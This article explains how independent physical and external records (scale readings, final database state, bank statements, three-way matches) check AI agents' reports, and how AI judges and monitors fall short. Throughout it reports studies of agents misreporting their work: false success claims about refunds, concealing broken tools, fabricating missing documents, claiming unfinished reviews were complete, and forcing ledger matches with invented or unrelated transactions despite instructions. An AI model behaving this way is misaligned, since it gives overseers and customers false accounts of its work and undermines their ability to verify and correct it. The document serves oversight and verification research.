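# Independent physical measurement as a check on AI agents

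## What makes a check on an agent independent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or machines, beyond answering questions. Agents order stock, keep accounts, run laboratory experiments and, more recently, move robot arms. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) reports that general-purpose models matched or beat purpose-trained robot controllers on many benchmarks within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An agent usually writes the report of its own work, and people act on that report. One way to check the report is to compare it with an independent physical measurement, such as a weight, count or temperature, that the agent had no part in making. Accountants and plant operators checked one another this way long before AI agents existed, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

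An agent running a warehouse's receiving dock might report that 40 boxes of 12 kg arrived. This is the *agent's report*, its claim about what it did or what is now true. The agent's software also keeps an internal log of every command and reply, and the log shows that the command to add 40 boxes to stock returned no error. The supplier's delivery note is an *external record* because someone other than the agent made it. The dock scale's reading of the load is a *physical measurement*, an external record that comes from an instrument or a count.

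Grid Robotics splits "did it work?" into four questions: whether the system accepted the request, whether execution ended, whether the intended physical effect holds, and whether that effect is what the user wanted. A log is good proof of only the first two. In the paper's example, a robot's grasping routine returns success because the arm followed its command, but the arm missed the cup, and the wrist camera shows it still on the shelf. Similarly, the warehouse log shows only that 40 boxes were added to a database.

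### Forty boxes on a scale

The report implies 40 × 12 = 480 kg. The scale reads 456 kg, with a standard error of 2 kg, which is the typical size of its random error. *Reconciliation* means comparing two records of the same thing and explaining every difference. The difference itself is the *residual*, in this case what the report implies minus what the scale measured:

480 kg − 456 kg = 24 kg, or 12 standard errors, or two boxes.

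If the scale's errors follow a normal distribution, a full load would give a gap this large less than once in 10³² weighings. The normal distribution is unreliable that far from the mean, so the exact figure isn't trustworthy, but the gap is too large to be ordinary scatter. Two boxes may be missing, or the supplier may have changed the packing so that there are 40 boxes at 11.4 kg each. Somebody may also have set the scale to subtract a 24 kg pallet when the load came without one, in which case the agent is right and the scale is wrong. A person could settle most of this in a minute by counting the boxes at the dock. Until then, the residual shows only that the two records disagree.

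The scale measures only mass, so 456 kg of coffee and 456 kg of sand give the same reading. No one can tell from that reading whether the goods are intact, whether anyone ordered them, or whether they were still on the dock an hour later. A residual of zero has the same limits, because 38 good boxes plus 24 kg of anything else also weigh 480 kg.

The 480 kg figure also depends on a nominal weight of 12 kg per box. If individual boxes vary around 12 kg with a standard deviation of 0.2 kg, forty of them add about 1.3 kg of scatter, and the combined standard error rises from 2 to about 2.4 kg, which is harmless. It would be worse if the typical box weighed 11.9 kg, because every correct delivery would then come in 4 kg light, and repeated weighing would not average that away.

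### Choosing the tolerance

Since even a correct delivery leaves some residual, the warehouse needs a *tolerance*: the largest residual that it accepts as ordinary measurement error or timing. Anything larger raises an alarm. A *false alarm* is an alarm over a correct report, and a *missed error* is a wrong report whose residual falls inside the tolerance. For a scale with a standard error of 2 kg and bell-shaped errors, the rates work out like this:

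| Tolerance | False alarm on a full load | One box (12 kg) missing, no alarm | 3 kg missing, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 32% | under 0.001% | 30% |
| 4 kg | 4.6% | 0.003% | 69% |
| 6 kg | 0.3% | 0.1% | 93% |
| 8 kg | 0.006% | 2.3% | 99% |
| 12 kg | under 0.001% | 50% | over 99.9% |

When whole boxes go missing, a tolerance of 6 kg keeps both false alarms and missed losses rare, because a box weighs six standard errors. The exact setting still matters in a busy warehouse. With 100 deliveries a day, one of them a box short, a 4 kg tolerance produces four or five false alarms for every real one, while 6 kg produces a false alarm about every four days. No tolerance in the table reliably catches someone who takes 3 kg out of a single box, and only a more precise scale helps with that. With a standard error of 1 kg and a tolerance of 2 kg, the false-alarm rate is the same 4.6% as in the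 4 kg row, but the share of 3 kg losses that go undetected drops from 69% to 16%.

Factory inspectors have long faced the same trade-off. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, calls the two mistakes "false acceptance" and "false rejection", and notes that with a given process and instrument, reducing the risk of one raises the risk of the other. (The guide reserves "tolerance" for the permissible range of the true value. A tolerance on residuals is closer to its "acceptance interval", the permissible range of the measured value.) In its worked example, a factory makes resistors that must be within 0.2 ohm of 1,500 ohms, and 90 in 100 are. The factory tests them with a fast meter and, to be careful, accepts only readings within 0.18 ohm. Out of 100 resistors, it accepts one bad one and rejects seven good ones, so 44%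 of the rejects are good.

How many false alarms are affordable depends on what an alarm sets in motion. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated this for monitors that watch simulated robot arms and, on an alarm, stop the arm and restart the task. If p is the share of runs that fail, the break-even false-alarm rate is

p/(1 − p) × (average running cost saved per failed run) ÷ (extra cost of one false alarm).

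Even if a detector spotted every failure immediately, false alarms on more than 2.0 to 3.3% of good runs would cause enough needless restarts to cancel out the time it saved. One real monitor, tuned to a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, left the robots worse off than no monitor at all. These figures come from a model in which a failed run wastes some time and then starts over. A warehouse can tolerate many more false alarms if a missed error means a lost shipment.

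### Five properties of a check

Independence, coverage, precision, delay and cost together decide how much a check is worth.

*Independence* is the degree to which a check can be right when the agent is wrong, because the two share no data, instrument, model or access. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), which covers nuclear and other hazardous sites, defines a person verifying an operation as independent if they are not influenced by watching it or taking part in it. A verifier who stands beside an operator while the operator reads the procedure, checks the label and turns the valve will naturally assume that all went well, even if the operator misread the label. So the verifier should come later, alone, and read the labels again. The guide makes an exception where a mistake could shut down critical equipment. In that case, the operator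 and the verifier identify the component separately and agree on the action before anyone touches it. An agent about to send an irreversible payment is in a similar situation.

A check can let through many more errors when it relies on the same faulty information as the agent. Suppose an agent gets 4 deliveries in 100 wrong and a check misses one error in 20. If the check's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, 0.2 wrong deliveries in 100 get through. Now suppose half of the agent's mistakes come from misprinted delivery notes that the check also relies on. The check passes all of those, so 2.1 wrong deliveries in 100 get through, about ten times as many. Improving the check barely helps if it still relies on the notes, because it can only catch more of the other errors, which account for 0.1 of the 2.1.

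*Coverage* is the part of the agent's report that a given check can confirm or refute. Auditors treat it separately from independence. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outside source above evidence from inside the company alone under the heading of reliability. A separate heading, relevance, covers whether a procedure tests the claim directly, whether it looks for overstatement or understatement, when it takes place and how finely it splits the total. A dock scale can be independent and still have no coverage of expiry dates. Software checks have the same limit. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) want an agent's output to be judged by a different component from the one that produced it, but they concede that a fixed rule passes any error it does not test for.

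Dividing a task differently can let checks catch more errors. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that whoever delegates work should first size each task to fit the available checks. For example, if a loading dock weighs each of four ten-box pallets separately against an expected 120 kg, a surplus on one pallet can't offset a shortage on another, as it could if the pallets were weighed together.

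*Precision* sets the smallest error that a check can catch, as with the 3 kg loss. *Delay* is the time from the action to the verdict. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had 66 failed robot runs in one test condition, and only 14 of them included a moment when the robot still had roughly an even chance of success if allowed to carry on. Adding a scripted recovery move raised the count to 34. An accurate alarm that comes after the last such moment is useless unless the run can be restarted.

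Independent checks require labour and instruments, interrupt work when they raise false alarms, and sometimes endanger the checker. The U.S. Department of Energy therefore lets a site skip independent verification of a component if having it in the wrong position would make no difference or would be obvious at once. If checking in person would expose the verifier to significant radiation, the site should use another method, such as process readings. An indicator light on a valve is not a sufficient reason to skip the check.

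### How independence gets lost

A check can lose its independence without anyone intending it. The dock example is a simple case of shared data. The agent copied "40" from the delivery note, and the warehouse then compares the agent's report with the same note, so the residual is zero whatever is on the dock.

A measurement is not an independent check if it relies on the same instrument the agent used. If the agent works out its box count from the dock scale and a clerk later confirms the count on the same scale, a 24 kg error in the scale makes both counts wrong. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that makes several supposedly separate instruments wrong together.

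Shared models are harder to notice. Two vision models trained on the same photographs may both count a hidden gap in a shrink-wrapped stack as a box. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, warns that even nominally separate components may make correlated errors if they share sensors, underlying models or training data. It recommends that evaluators identify the kinds of failure that the acting model and the verifying model both miss. A digital twin, a computer model of a particular physical system, has the same weakness when it is updated with data from the sensors whose readings are in doubt.

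Write access is the most direct of these problems. An agent that can edit the scale's records or widen the tolerance can clear a 24 kg residual without moving a box, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that write and maintain the tests used to score them. To measure how far those scores drift from real performance, the experimenters run a separate evaluation and keep its results out of every file and prompt the agent can read.

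An agent can also handle an outside record before it reaches the checker. The PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) describes a new audit rule for companies that hand over external information in electronic form. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, and must not simply treat it as external evidence. A checker should be equally suspicious of a weighing ticket that the agent downloaded, renamed and filed. Getting the ticket from whoever runs the scale is better. An older PCAOB text similarly ranks evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence that arrives indirectly.

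### A second model as the checker

A convenient way to check an agent is to have another AI model read the agent's account and judge whether the work is done. Park and Choi (2026) point out in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* that when an agent writes that the metrics improved, a judge that reads only the transcript can assess the sentence but cannot look at the metrics. Two mornings at the dock, one with 40 boxes and one with 38, can produce identical transcripts, and such a judge cannot tell them apart, however capable it is. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality from information theory, which holds that processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about an event. Park and Choi therefore argue that what an evaluator is grounded in, meaning the evidence it can access, matters more than how good the evaluator is.

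The argument does not apply when the transcript itself contains the outcome, such as a test suite that ran and passed or a file that exists, because a reader can verify it there. A reader can also catch a report that contradicts its own log, for example when the summary lists 40 boxes but the log shows 38 barcode scans. A false success (a failed task that the agent reports as done) sometimes leaves such contradictions. Connecting the second model to the dock scale removes the objection, but the scale then supplies the evidence, and a one-line subtraction would work as well. A reader can assess more than any instrument can, including whether a customer got a courteous answer or whether 40 boxes were a sensible thing to order, neither of which a scale can measure.

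## Customer-service agents checked against the database

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's AI agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, when the airline's database contains no such refund. The paper calls this false success and measures how common it is by comparing what agents claim with the final state of a database. The agent can change the database through its tools, but its messages to the customer don't affect it, so what the agent claims may not match what the database contains.

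### How a database shows the outcome

Most of Advani's runs come from tau2-bench, a public test in which one AI model plays a customer and the agent under test serves that customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes its airline, retail and telecom tasks. The simulated shop's database holds 500 users and 1,000 orders, which the agent can change with seven functions. When an airline or retail conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have left. In the $686 case, the correct actions leave a refund entry, so a run without one fails, however the agent worded its reply. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the agent in an airline or retail run must also have given the customer all the essential information, so a run can fail even if the database is correct.

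The other test, AppWorld, simulates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and the payment service Venmo. *ProST* (2025) counts 101 database tables behind them, which hold data on about 100 fictional users. Agents work by writing code, and automated tests then inspect the tables. At the end, an agent can write "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody has to interpret its prose.

### How often agents claimed success

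Advani collected 9,876 tau2-bench runs from eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by phrases in the agent's last message. "Successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase or neither were labeled ambiguous. In a sample of 200 failures, a human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

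| Tasks | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of failures. Most runs succeeded, so only about one airline or retail run in ten ended in a false success. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

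The phrase matching is somewhat loose. It finds failed runs that end confidently, but it doesn't check whether a refund the agent claims is missing from the database. An agent that issued a refund but forgot the customer's second request could truthfully write "your refund has been processed" and still be counted as a false success.

AppWorld avoids that problem because its status field is explicit. Of 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had "success" in the field. These runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and only the two agent designs that ever wrote "fail". Advani also left out runs that stopped without writing a status. Counting the 1,042 such runs from the same two designs as failures would lower the share to about 49%, close to the airline and retail figures.

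### AI judges and word counts

Advani also had AI judges read the transcripts and scored the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Five judge models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were each tested with five prompts. The highest score on tau2-bench was 0.640, from Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message deleted. Sonnet scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the list of expected actions.

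Advani attributes this to confident wording. On a failure scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored runs with confident closings 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs that admitted failure, whatever had happened. Park and Choi point out that a judge cannot see beyond its transcript, but that is only part of the explanation. These transcripts included the tool calls and their results, so a careful reader could notice if the agent never called the refund function.

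Judges also scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but that is weak evidence against them. The sample was 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task. All 200 had failed, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score 0.5. A classifier reached 0.95 on AppWorld by separating agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which the status field already shows.

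On tau2-bench, simple text classifiers based on how often words and word pairs occur did better than the judges, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from their training data. Phrases in the closing message had also been used to define the labels, so Advani retrained a classifier without that message. In an easier test, where tasks could also appear in the training data, the AUROC fell only from 0.934 to 0.924.

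Advani also reports that when each method flags its most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were not false successes. The published precision figures imply that the two methods were tested on different mixes of runs, with false successes making up about 7% of the classifier's runs and nearly half of the judge's. Flagging 10% of the judge's runs could therefore catch at most about 21% of the false successes among them, so the AUROC comparison is fairer.

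Classifiers based on word counts also transfer poorly between domains. One trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a detector based on text similarity on runs from an earlier version of the benchmark. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer. The paper's AI judge did no better than chance, at 0.433.

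Judges can do much better with the right records and instructions. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in a simulated refund desk. When a fault left the reply unchanged, a small model that saw only the request and the reply flagged the faulty runs no more often than the matching correct runs. Given the full record and told to check each step, the same model caught all 200 of those faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. It still missed most of the promises that Mohammadi had added to the reply.

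*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model on reports from real programming sessions. People who compared 435 reports with the work records found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. A detector built on GPT-6 Astra compared each claim with the same records and scored 93% on macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The same model scored about 80% when asked in one line to find unfaithful claims. Advani's checklist and turn-by-turn prompts also asked for careful checking but barely helped, so better models may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

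### Does a second observer explain the 3%?

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer has a phone with 15 functions for reading its state and 15 for changing it. If the agent claims that mobile data is back, the customer can look at the status bar and reply that it isn't. Airline and retail customers have no such tools, so they depend on what the agent tells them. False success made up nearly half of failures without this second observer and 3% with it, but the difference may have other causes.

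Advani calls this a hypothesis, since there is only one telecom domain and it produced just 15 false successes. Telecom also differs in its tasks and its scoring. A telecom customer wants a fault repaired, and can see whether the repair worked before the conversation ends. Telecom runs need only satisfy specific conditions, such as the phone having service, so an agent that truthfully reports one finished action is less likely to fail over some other detail.

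Errors by the simulated customers can also make an agent fail. In conversations that Barres and colleagues checked by hand, the customer made an error serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom cases. If the customer asks for the wrong thing, the agent may do it, report it truthfully and still fail the database check.

Advani's phrases also fit refunds and reservations better than phone problems. For example, "Your data is working again" matches none of them and would count as ambiguous. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be about 21%.

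A second observer probably helps, but the 3% doesn't show how much. A better experiment would keep the same telecom tasks and scoring but remove the customer's ability to read the phone, changing nothing else.

### Agents that conceal a known failure

An agent may wrongly announce a refund because it missed an error. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested 11 models on 200 tasks. Each task had a broken tool, a missing file or wrong information, and the user saw only the final answer. The paper defines "upward deception" as a final report that makes the run look more successful than it was, so identifying it doesn't require proof of intent.

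| Obstacle | Average share of runs that concealed it |
|---|---|
| File-reading tool disabled | 62.5% |
| File lacks the needed information | 76.4% |
| File unreadable, similar file beside it | 53.6% |
| Download tool missing | 72.1% |
| Requested document does not exist | 60.7% |

To count in the third row, the agent also had to use the similar file without saying so. When the document didn't exist, agents fabricated it in 45% of runs and gave no hint that the file was synthetic. GPT-5 never did this, but in 62.5% of runs it concealed that the reading tool was disabled. GPT-5 was also the judge in this study. It had a narrower task than Advani's judges because the experimenters knew what they had broken, so it mainly had to decide whether the answer disclosed it.

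Telling agents not to guess and to report problems reduced concealment in three models from 64–83% to 25–50%. Guo and colleagues also tried a dedicated tool for reporting failure. The tool reduced concealment from 92.5% to 25% when the file reader was disabled, but only from 90% to 67.5% when the file was irrelevant.

### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models still overstate their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, on reviewing sets of files. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have finished, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention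 the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The experimenters chose demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary work.

In robot tasks, *RUIBench* (2026) found that 82.1% of failed runs with Claude Code and 70.9% with Codex ended with the agent claiming completion, usually without checking the scene again. A fresh AI judge that saw only the final camera images the agent already had recognised 70.2% and 80.9% of these false claims, respectively. The agents often had the evidence but didn't use it, which makes a separate observer a more plausible remedy. *CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot test, reports lower rates of false claims, between 15% and 34% of failed attempts across three configurations.

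Anthropic says its Mythos 5.1 model is less likely than its predecessors to say it has completed tasks when it hasn't. That may be real progress, but a company can't tell from a lower rate which of today's refunds are missing.

### What a database entry leaves out

A company could prevent the $686 error by blocking the message until a matching refund entry exists. But a check of the final state does not cover the steps the agent took to reach it. In Mohammadi's refund desk, an agent can pay the right amount without first checking whether the customer is eligible and still produce the same outcome as a correct run. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent's first attempt to deliver audio clips failed. One agent admitted the failure, while the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later completed the delivery, and the automatic check gave both full scores.

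An entry can also be wrong. If a checker looks only for a file with the requested name, a document the agent invented will pass. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, found agents mistaking a command they had issued, or a screen that looked right, for a saved result.

A refund entry isn't a payment, even if it is saved and accurate. *Position* (2026) notes that AppWorld agents can act without spending real money, and tau2-bench's simulated airline likewise isn't connected to a bank. In a real company, the database may show a refund that the payment processor later rejects, or the return of a pair of shoes that never reached the warehouse. The agent's own tools may have created both entries. To confirm the refund and the return, the company needs a record from the bank or card processor and someone at the warehouse who has the shoes.

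## Bookkeeping agents and the bank statement

If an airline's agent enters a $686 refund in the books but no money leaves the airline's account, the bank balance will be $686 higher than the books imply. Accountants find gaps like this through bank reconciliation, comparing a company's record of its cash with the bank's. Smith (2023), in *From the Editor's Desk*, a University of North Carolina finance newsletter, gives purchases and returns as examples of records that staff can verify this way. AI agents now do reconciliations themselves, which can weaken the check, because an agent that chooses which items to match can make the totals agree without finding out what caused the gap.

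### Double entry and reconciliation

A company's ledger is its record of transactions, sorted into accounts such as cash, rent and sales. Under double entry, a bookkeeper records every transaction in at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits. When the company pays $1,200 in rent, for example, the bookkeeper credits cash by $1,200, which reduces it, and debits rent expense by the same amount. Total debits must then equal total credits, so a mistyped figure on one side causes a mismatch. This check misses a balanced entry for a payment that never took place, because it only compares the ledger's entries with each other.

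The bank statement is an external record. Suppose that at the end of the month the ledger shows $52,300 in cash and the bank shows $50,900. Part of the difference comes from timing. The company has recorded an $800 deposit that the bank hasn't processed yet, known as a deposit in transit, and has written $1,900 of cheques that suppliers haven't cashed.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bank statement balance | $50,900 |
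| Add deposit in transit | + $800 |
| Subtract uncleared cheques | − $1,900 |
| Adjusted bank balance | $49,800 |
| Ledger balance | $52,300 |
| Left to explain | $2,500 |

The ledger shows $2,500 more than the bank's figures support. A customer's cheque may have bounced, someone may have entered a customer's payment twice, or a thief may have withdrawn the money. The gap could also be the net result of two errors, such as a $3,000 withdrawal and a $500 receipt that are both missing from the ledger. The response depends on the cause. After a bounced cheque, the company has to ask the customer for the money again, and after a theft it has to call the bank.

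*FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026), which tests how well AI systems diagnose such gaps, also treats a mismatch as a symptom. When a payment is in the ledger but missing from the bank statement, the bank may still be processing it, the transfer may have failed, or someone may have linked the payment to the wrong bank transaction.

### Forced matches

Suppose a bookkeeping agent has to bring the difference to zero before it can close the month. It could credit cash and debit office supplies by $2,500 each. The entry balances, the ledger's cash balance falls to $49,800, and the difference is gone. But if the real cause was a bounced cheque, the customer still owes $2,500 and nobody is likely to ask for it. Bookkeepers call such an entry a plug, and they were making them long before AI agents existed.

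The agent could also leave the ledger alone and list an old, unrelated deposit as still in transit. Say a different customer paid in $2,500 in March and the bank processed it that week. Counting that deposit a second time raises the adjusted bank balance to $52,300, which again matches the ledger. A person can catch this by reading the next statement, because a real deposit in transit normally turns up within days. In AI Lab Library's worked exercise *Step 5, Bank reconciliation*, the company records a deposit on 31 December and it reaches the bank on 2 January.

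The agent doesn't need a single entry of the right size, because it can combine several. In a ledger of 100 entries with random amounts up to $2,000, there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four entries, and on average about six of those combinations add up to exactly $2,500.00. For combinations of five, the average is about 38. A total that agrees to the cent is therefore weak evidence if the agent was free to search for items that produce it.

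The evidence is much better if every item has to match individually. PyStatsV1's *Business Chapter 6*, a teaching text, matches ledger and bank entries by transaction number or link where there is one, and otherwise by amount, date and description. Matching by amount, date and description involves some guesswork. Ghawate's data treats the link between a payment and a bank transaction as an inference, whereas the accounting system stores the link between an invoice and its payment.

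A ledger can also agree with the bank statement because it was derived from it. The AI Lab Library exercise builds its ledger from the bank statements, so the two match until the exercise adds timing differences. An agent that keeps books from an automatic bank feed also derives its ledger from the bank's records. Comparing the balances can still reveal a transaction that the agent imported twice or missed, but it can't reveal a sale that nobody invoiced.

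### The three-way match

A bank statement shows that money left the account, but not whether the company received anything for it. Many companies therefore check purchases with a three-way match, which compares the purchase order, the warehouse's record of goods received and the supplier's invoice. Suppose a company orders 100 units at $10 each, the warehouse receives 90 and the supplier invoices for 100. The company pays 90 × $10 = $900 and withholds the other $100 until the missing units arrive or the supplier cancels the charge. Checking the invoice against the order can reveal a wrong price or goods that nobody asked for, and checking it against the warehouse's record can reveal a short delivery.

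Companies give these steps to different people, a practice known as separation of duties. A buyer places the order, a warehouse worker records the delivery, a clerk checks the invoice and somebody else releases the payment. A clerk who could do all of this alone could invent a supplier, create a matching order, delivery receipt and invoice for 100 units, and send $1,000 to their own bank account. When the duties are separate, the same fraud takes at least two people, and someone other than the person who made an honest mistake has a chance to catch it.

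An agent with write access to all three records can defeat the match as easily as that clerk. If told to resolve the ten-unit difference, it could change the receipt from 90 to 100 and approve the full $1,000. Dividing the work among several agents helps only if each has its own login and can't edit the others' records. Even then, somebody still has to count the goods, and copies of one model may share the same mistakes.

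### AccountingBench

In July 2025 the AI company Penrose published AccountingBench, which tested whether models could keep a real company's books for a year. That company sold software subscriptions and had millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose compared the models' balances with a human accountant's, and Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) summarises the results. After the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1%, but later in the year balances were out by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

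Members of the Penrose team explained the set-up in a Hacker News discussion, which Frontpage reproduces. The models started with eight months of past transactions as a guide, and could search the company's data and write their own code. At each month-end they had to reconcile the accounts, which meant identifying for themselves the transactions that made up the difference between the ledger balance and the closing balance on the statement.

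The models kept passing this check while their books got worse. Penrose reported that they invented transactions or used unrelated ones to make the numbers add up. One model, struggling with plus and minus signs, wrote in its log: "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Using an old transaction this way is a forced match, as with the old deposit from March.

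Penrose had told the models not to game the check. A team member said that the instruction reduced the behaviour at first, but that the models eventually ignored it. Another described the errors as closer to reward hacking (satisfying the test without doing the task) than to pure hallucination. Claude and Grok kept trying until they got past the check, while a few other models gave up. For a bookkeeper, giving up is the better failure, because the owner can see an unreconciled $2,500 difference and knows where to look.

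Forced matches also help explain why the errors grew. One month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance, so an error that the agent hides in March is still there in April, when there are more transactions to search. In later months some opening balances were more than $100,000 away from the bank's. The models then did nothing or made a quick first pass without removing duplicates. Penrose cleared the agent's working context every month, but the mistakes stayed in the ledger, so an overlong conversation can't be the whole explanation.

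The bank check couldn't catch some errors. For example, Claude recorded a web-hosting bill as a software subscription, when it should have counted towards the cost of providing the company's product. The same amount of cash left the account either way, so the bank balance couldn't reveal the mistake.

AccountingBench covers one company, and its chart shows the most accurate of three runs, so a typical run was probably worse. The models it tested are also well over a year old, and newer ones are much better at long tasks. But the weakness in the check doesn't depend on the model, because a more capable agent is also better at finding four entries that add up to $2,500.

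### Right amounts, wrong documents

A forced match produces the right total with the wrong explanation. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured totals and explanations separately. Each of its 710 records is a bundle of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other papers from a fictional business. In 480 of them, the model must write ledger entries, cite the documents behind each entry and produce a balance sheet, which lists what the business owns and owes. The other 230 contain a contradiction, which the model should report instead of producing a balance sheet. In one example, a business charges a customer no sales tax based on an expired exemption certificate.

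The best of six models, GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Several models wrote better entries than their balance sheets suggested. When the experimenters ran DeepSeek Chat's entries through their own ledger program, the balance sheet came out correct 47% of the time, but only 7% of the balance sheets the model wrote itself were correct. A company could fix this part of the problem by leaving the addition to ordinary accounting software.

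Wrong citations are harder to fix. On a smaller set of 143 records, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries whose accounts and amounts were correct. Stronger instructions to cite carefully lowered this by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4, so the model's main difficulty was choosing among similar documents. If a company owes two suppliers $400 each and an agent cites the wrong invoice when recording a payment, the total owed is still correct, but one supplier may get paid twice and the other not at all.

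Ghawate found a similar pattern in 2,250 simulated cases that run from purchase order to bank payment, a third of which contain no real fault. In 311 of 437 test cases, a language model named the right cause but returned records that didn't meet the benchmark's standard of evidence. That standard is strict, and sometimes requires showing that a record is missing, such as the bank transaction that should match a payment. Even so, a manager who saw only the diagnoses would have rated the system much higher than one who also asked for the supporting records.

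The model's accuracy depended heavily on which records it received. It was right in 2% of cases when a search tool picked out records with similar wording, and in 72% when the tool followed stored links between orders, invoices and payments. A conventional machine-learning classifier reached 95%, but its features suited the way Ghawate built the data, and it didn't have to search for evidence.

### Feedback from the ledger

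Tumpati and colleagues also tried showing models the result of a check. Their program compared a model's balance sheet with the one implied by its own entries, then sent back the differences. For example, the program might report that the model had submitted current assets of $48,500 but its entries gave $51,300, a difference of −$2,800. The feedback didn't include the correct answer, and the model had one chance to revise.

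On ordinary records this worked very well. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in all three models tested. But the same models became worse at identifying contradictions:

| Model | Change in contradictions identified | Net change, of 23 records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −13 points | 3 fewer |
| Qwen 3 235B | −17 points | 4 fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −52 points | 12 fewer |

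The last column reflects the size of the test, which had only 23 contradictory records. Gemini's drop wasn't statistically significant and Qwen's is based on four records, but Haiku's is too large to dismiss. A second round of feedback slightly improved Gemini's balance sheets but increased its loss on contradictions to 22 points, which was statistically significant.

Tumpati and colleagues attribute the losses to the content of the message. A model given a list of differences will tend to make the balance sheet agree, and has no reason to reread a tax certificate if it hasn't noticed that the certificate expired. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because a contradiction missed on the first attempt would have counted as a miss even without feedback. For the score to fall, models must also have withdrawn or changed correct warnings, or given fewer of them in the first place.

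In both cases, the feedback measured agreement between two things the model had written, and that agreement improved. This was useful when the entries were right and the balance sheet was wrong. When the documents contradicted each other, the model needed to stop, but the message reported a $2,800 difference without indicating that it should. A company that shows an agent why it failed a check likewise risks getting figures that agree when the agent should have stopped.

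The effect could be stronger in training, where changes to a model's behaviour last beyond one conversation. A Penrose team member said on Frontpage that accounting suits reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results, because rewards for intermediate steps are fairly easy to devise. If one of those rewards is for a zero difference at month-end, a plug entry earns it as an honest explanation would, usually with less work.

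### Two records with the same mistake

An agent can also accept records that already match but are both wrong. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a task set at a fictional law firm that pays some costs for its clients and recovers them later. The firm had recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as its own expense, when it should have recorded them as money to recover. The firm's list of client costs and the corresponding ledger account therefore both showed $0.00. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reported that the two reconciled and that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment. It hadn't opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees.

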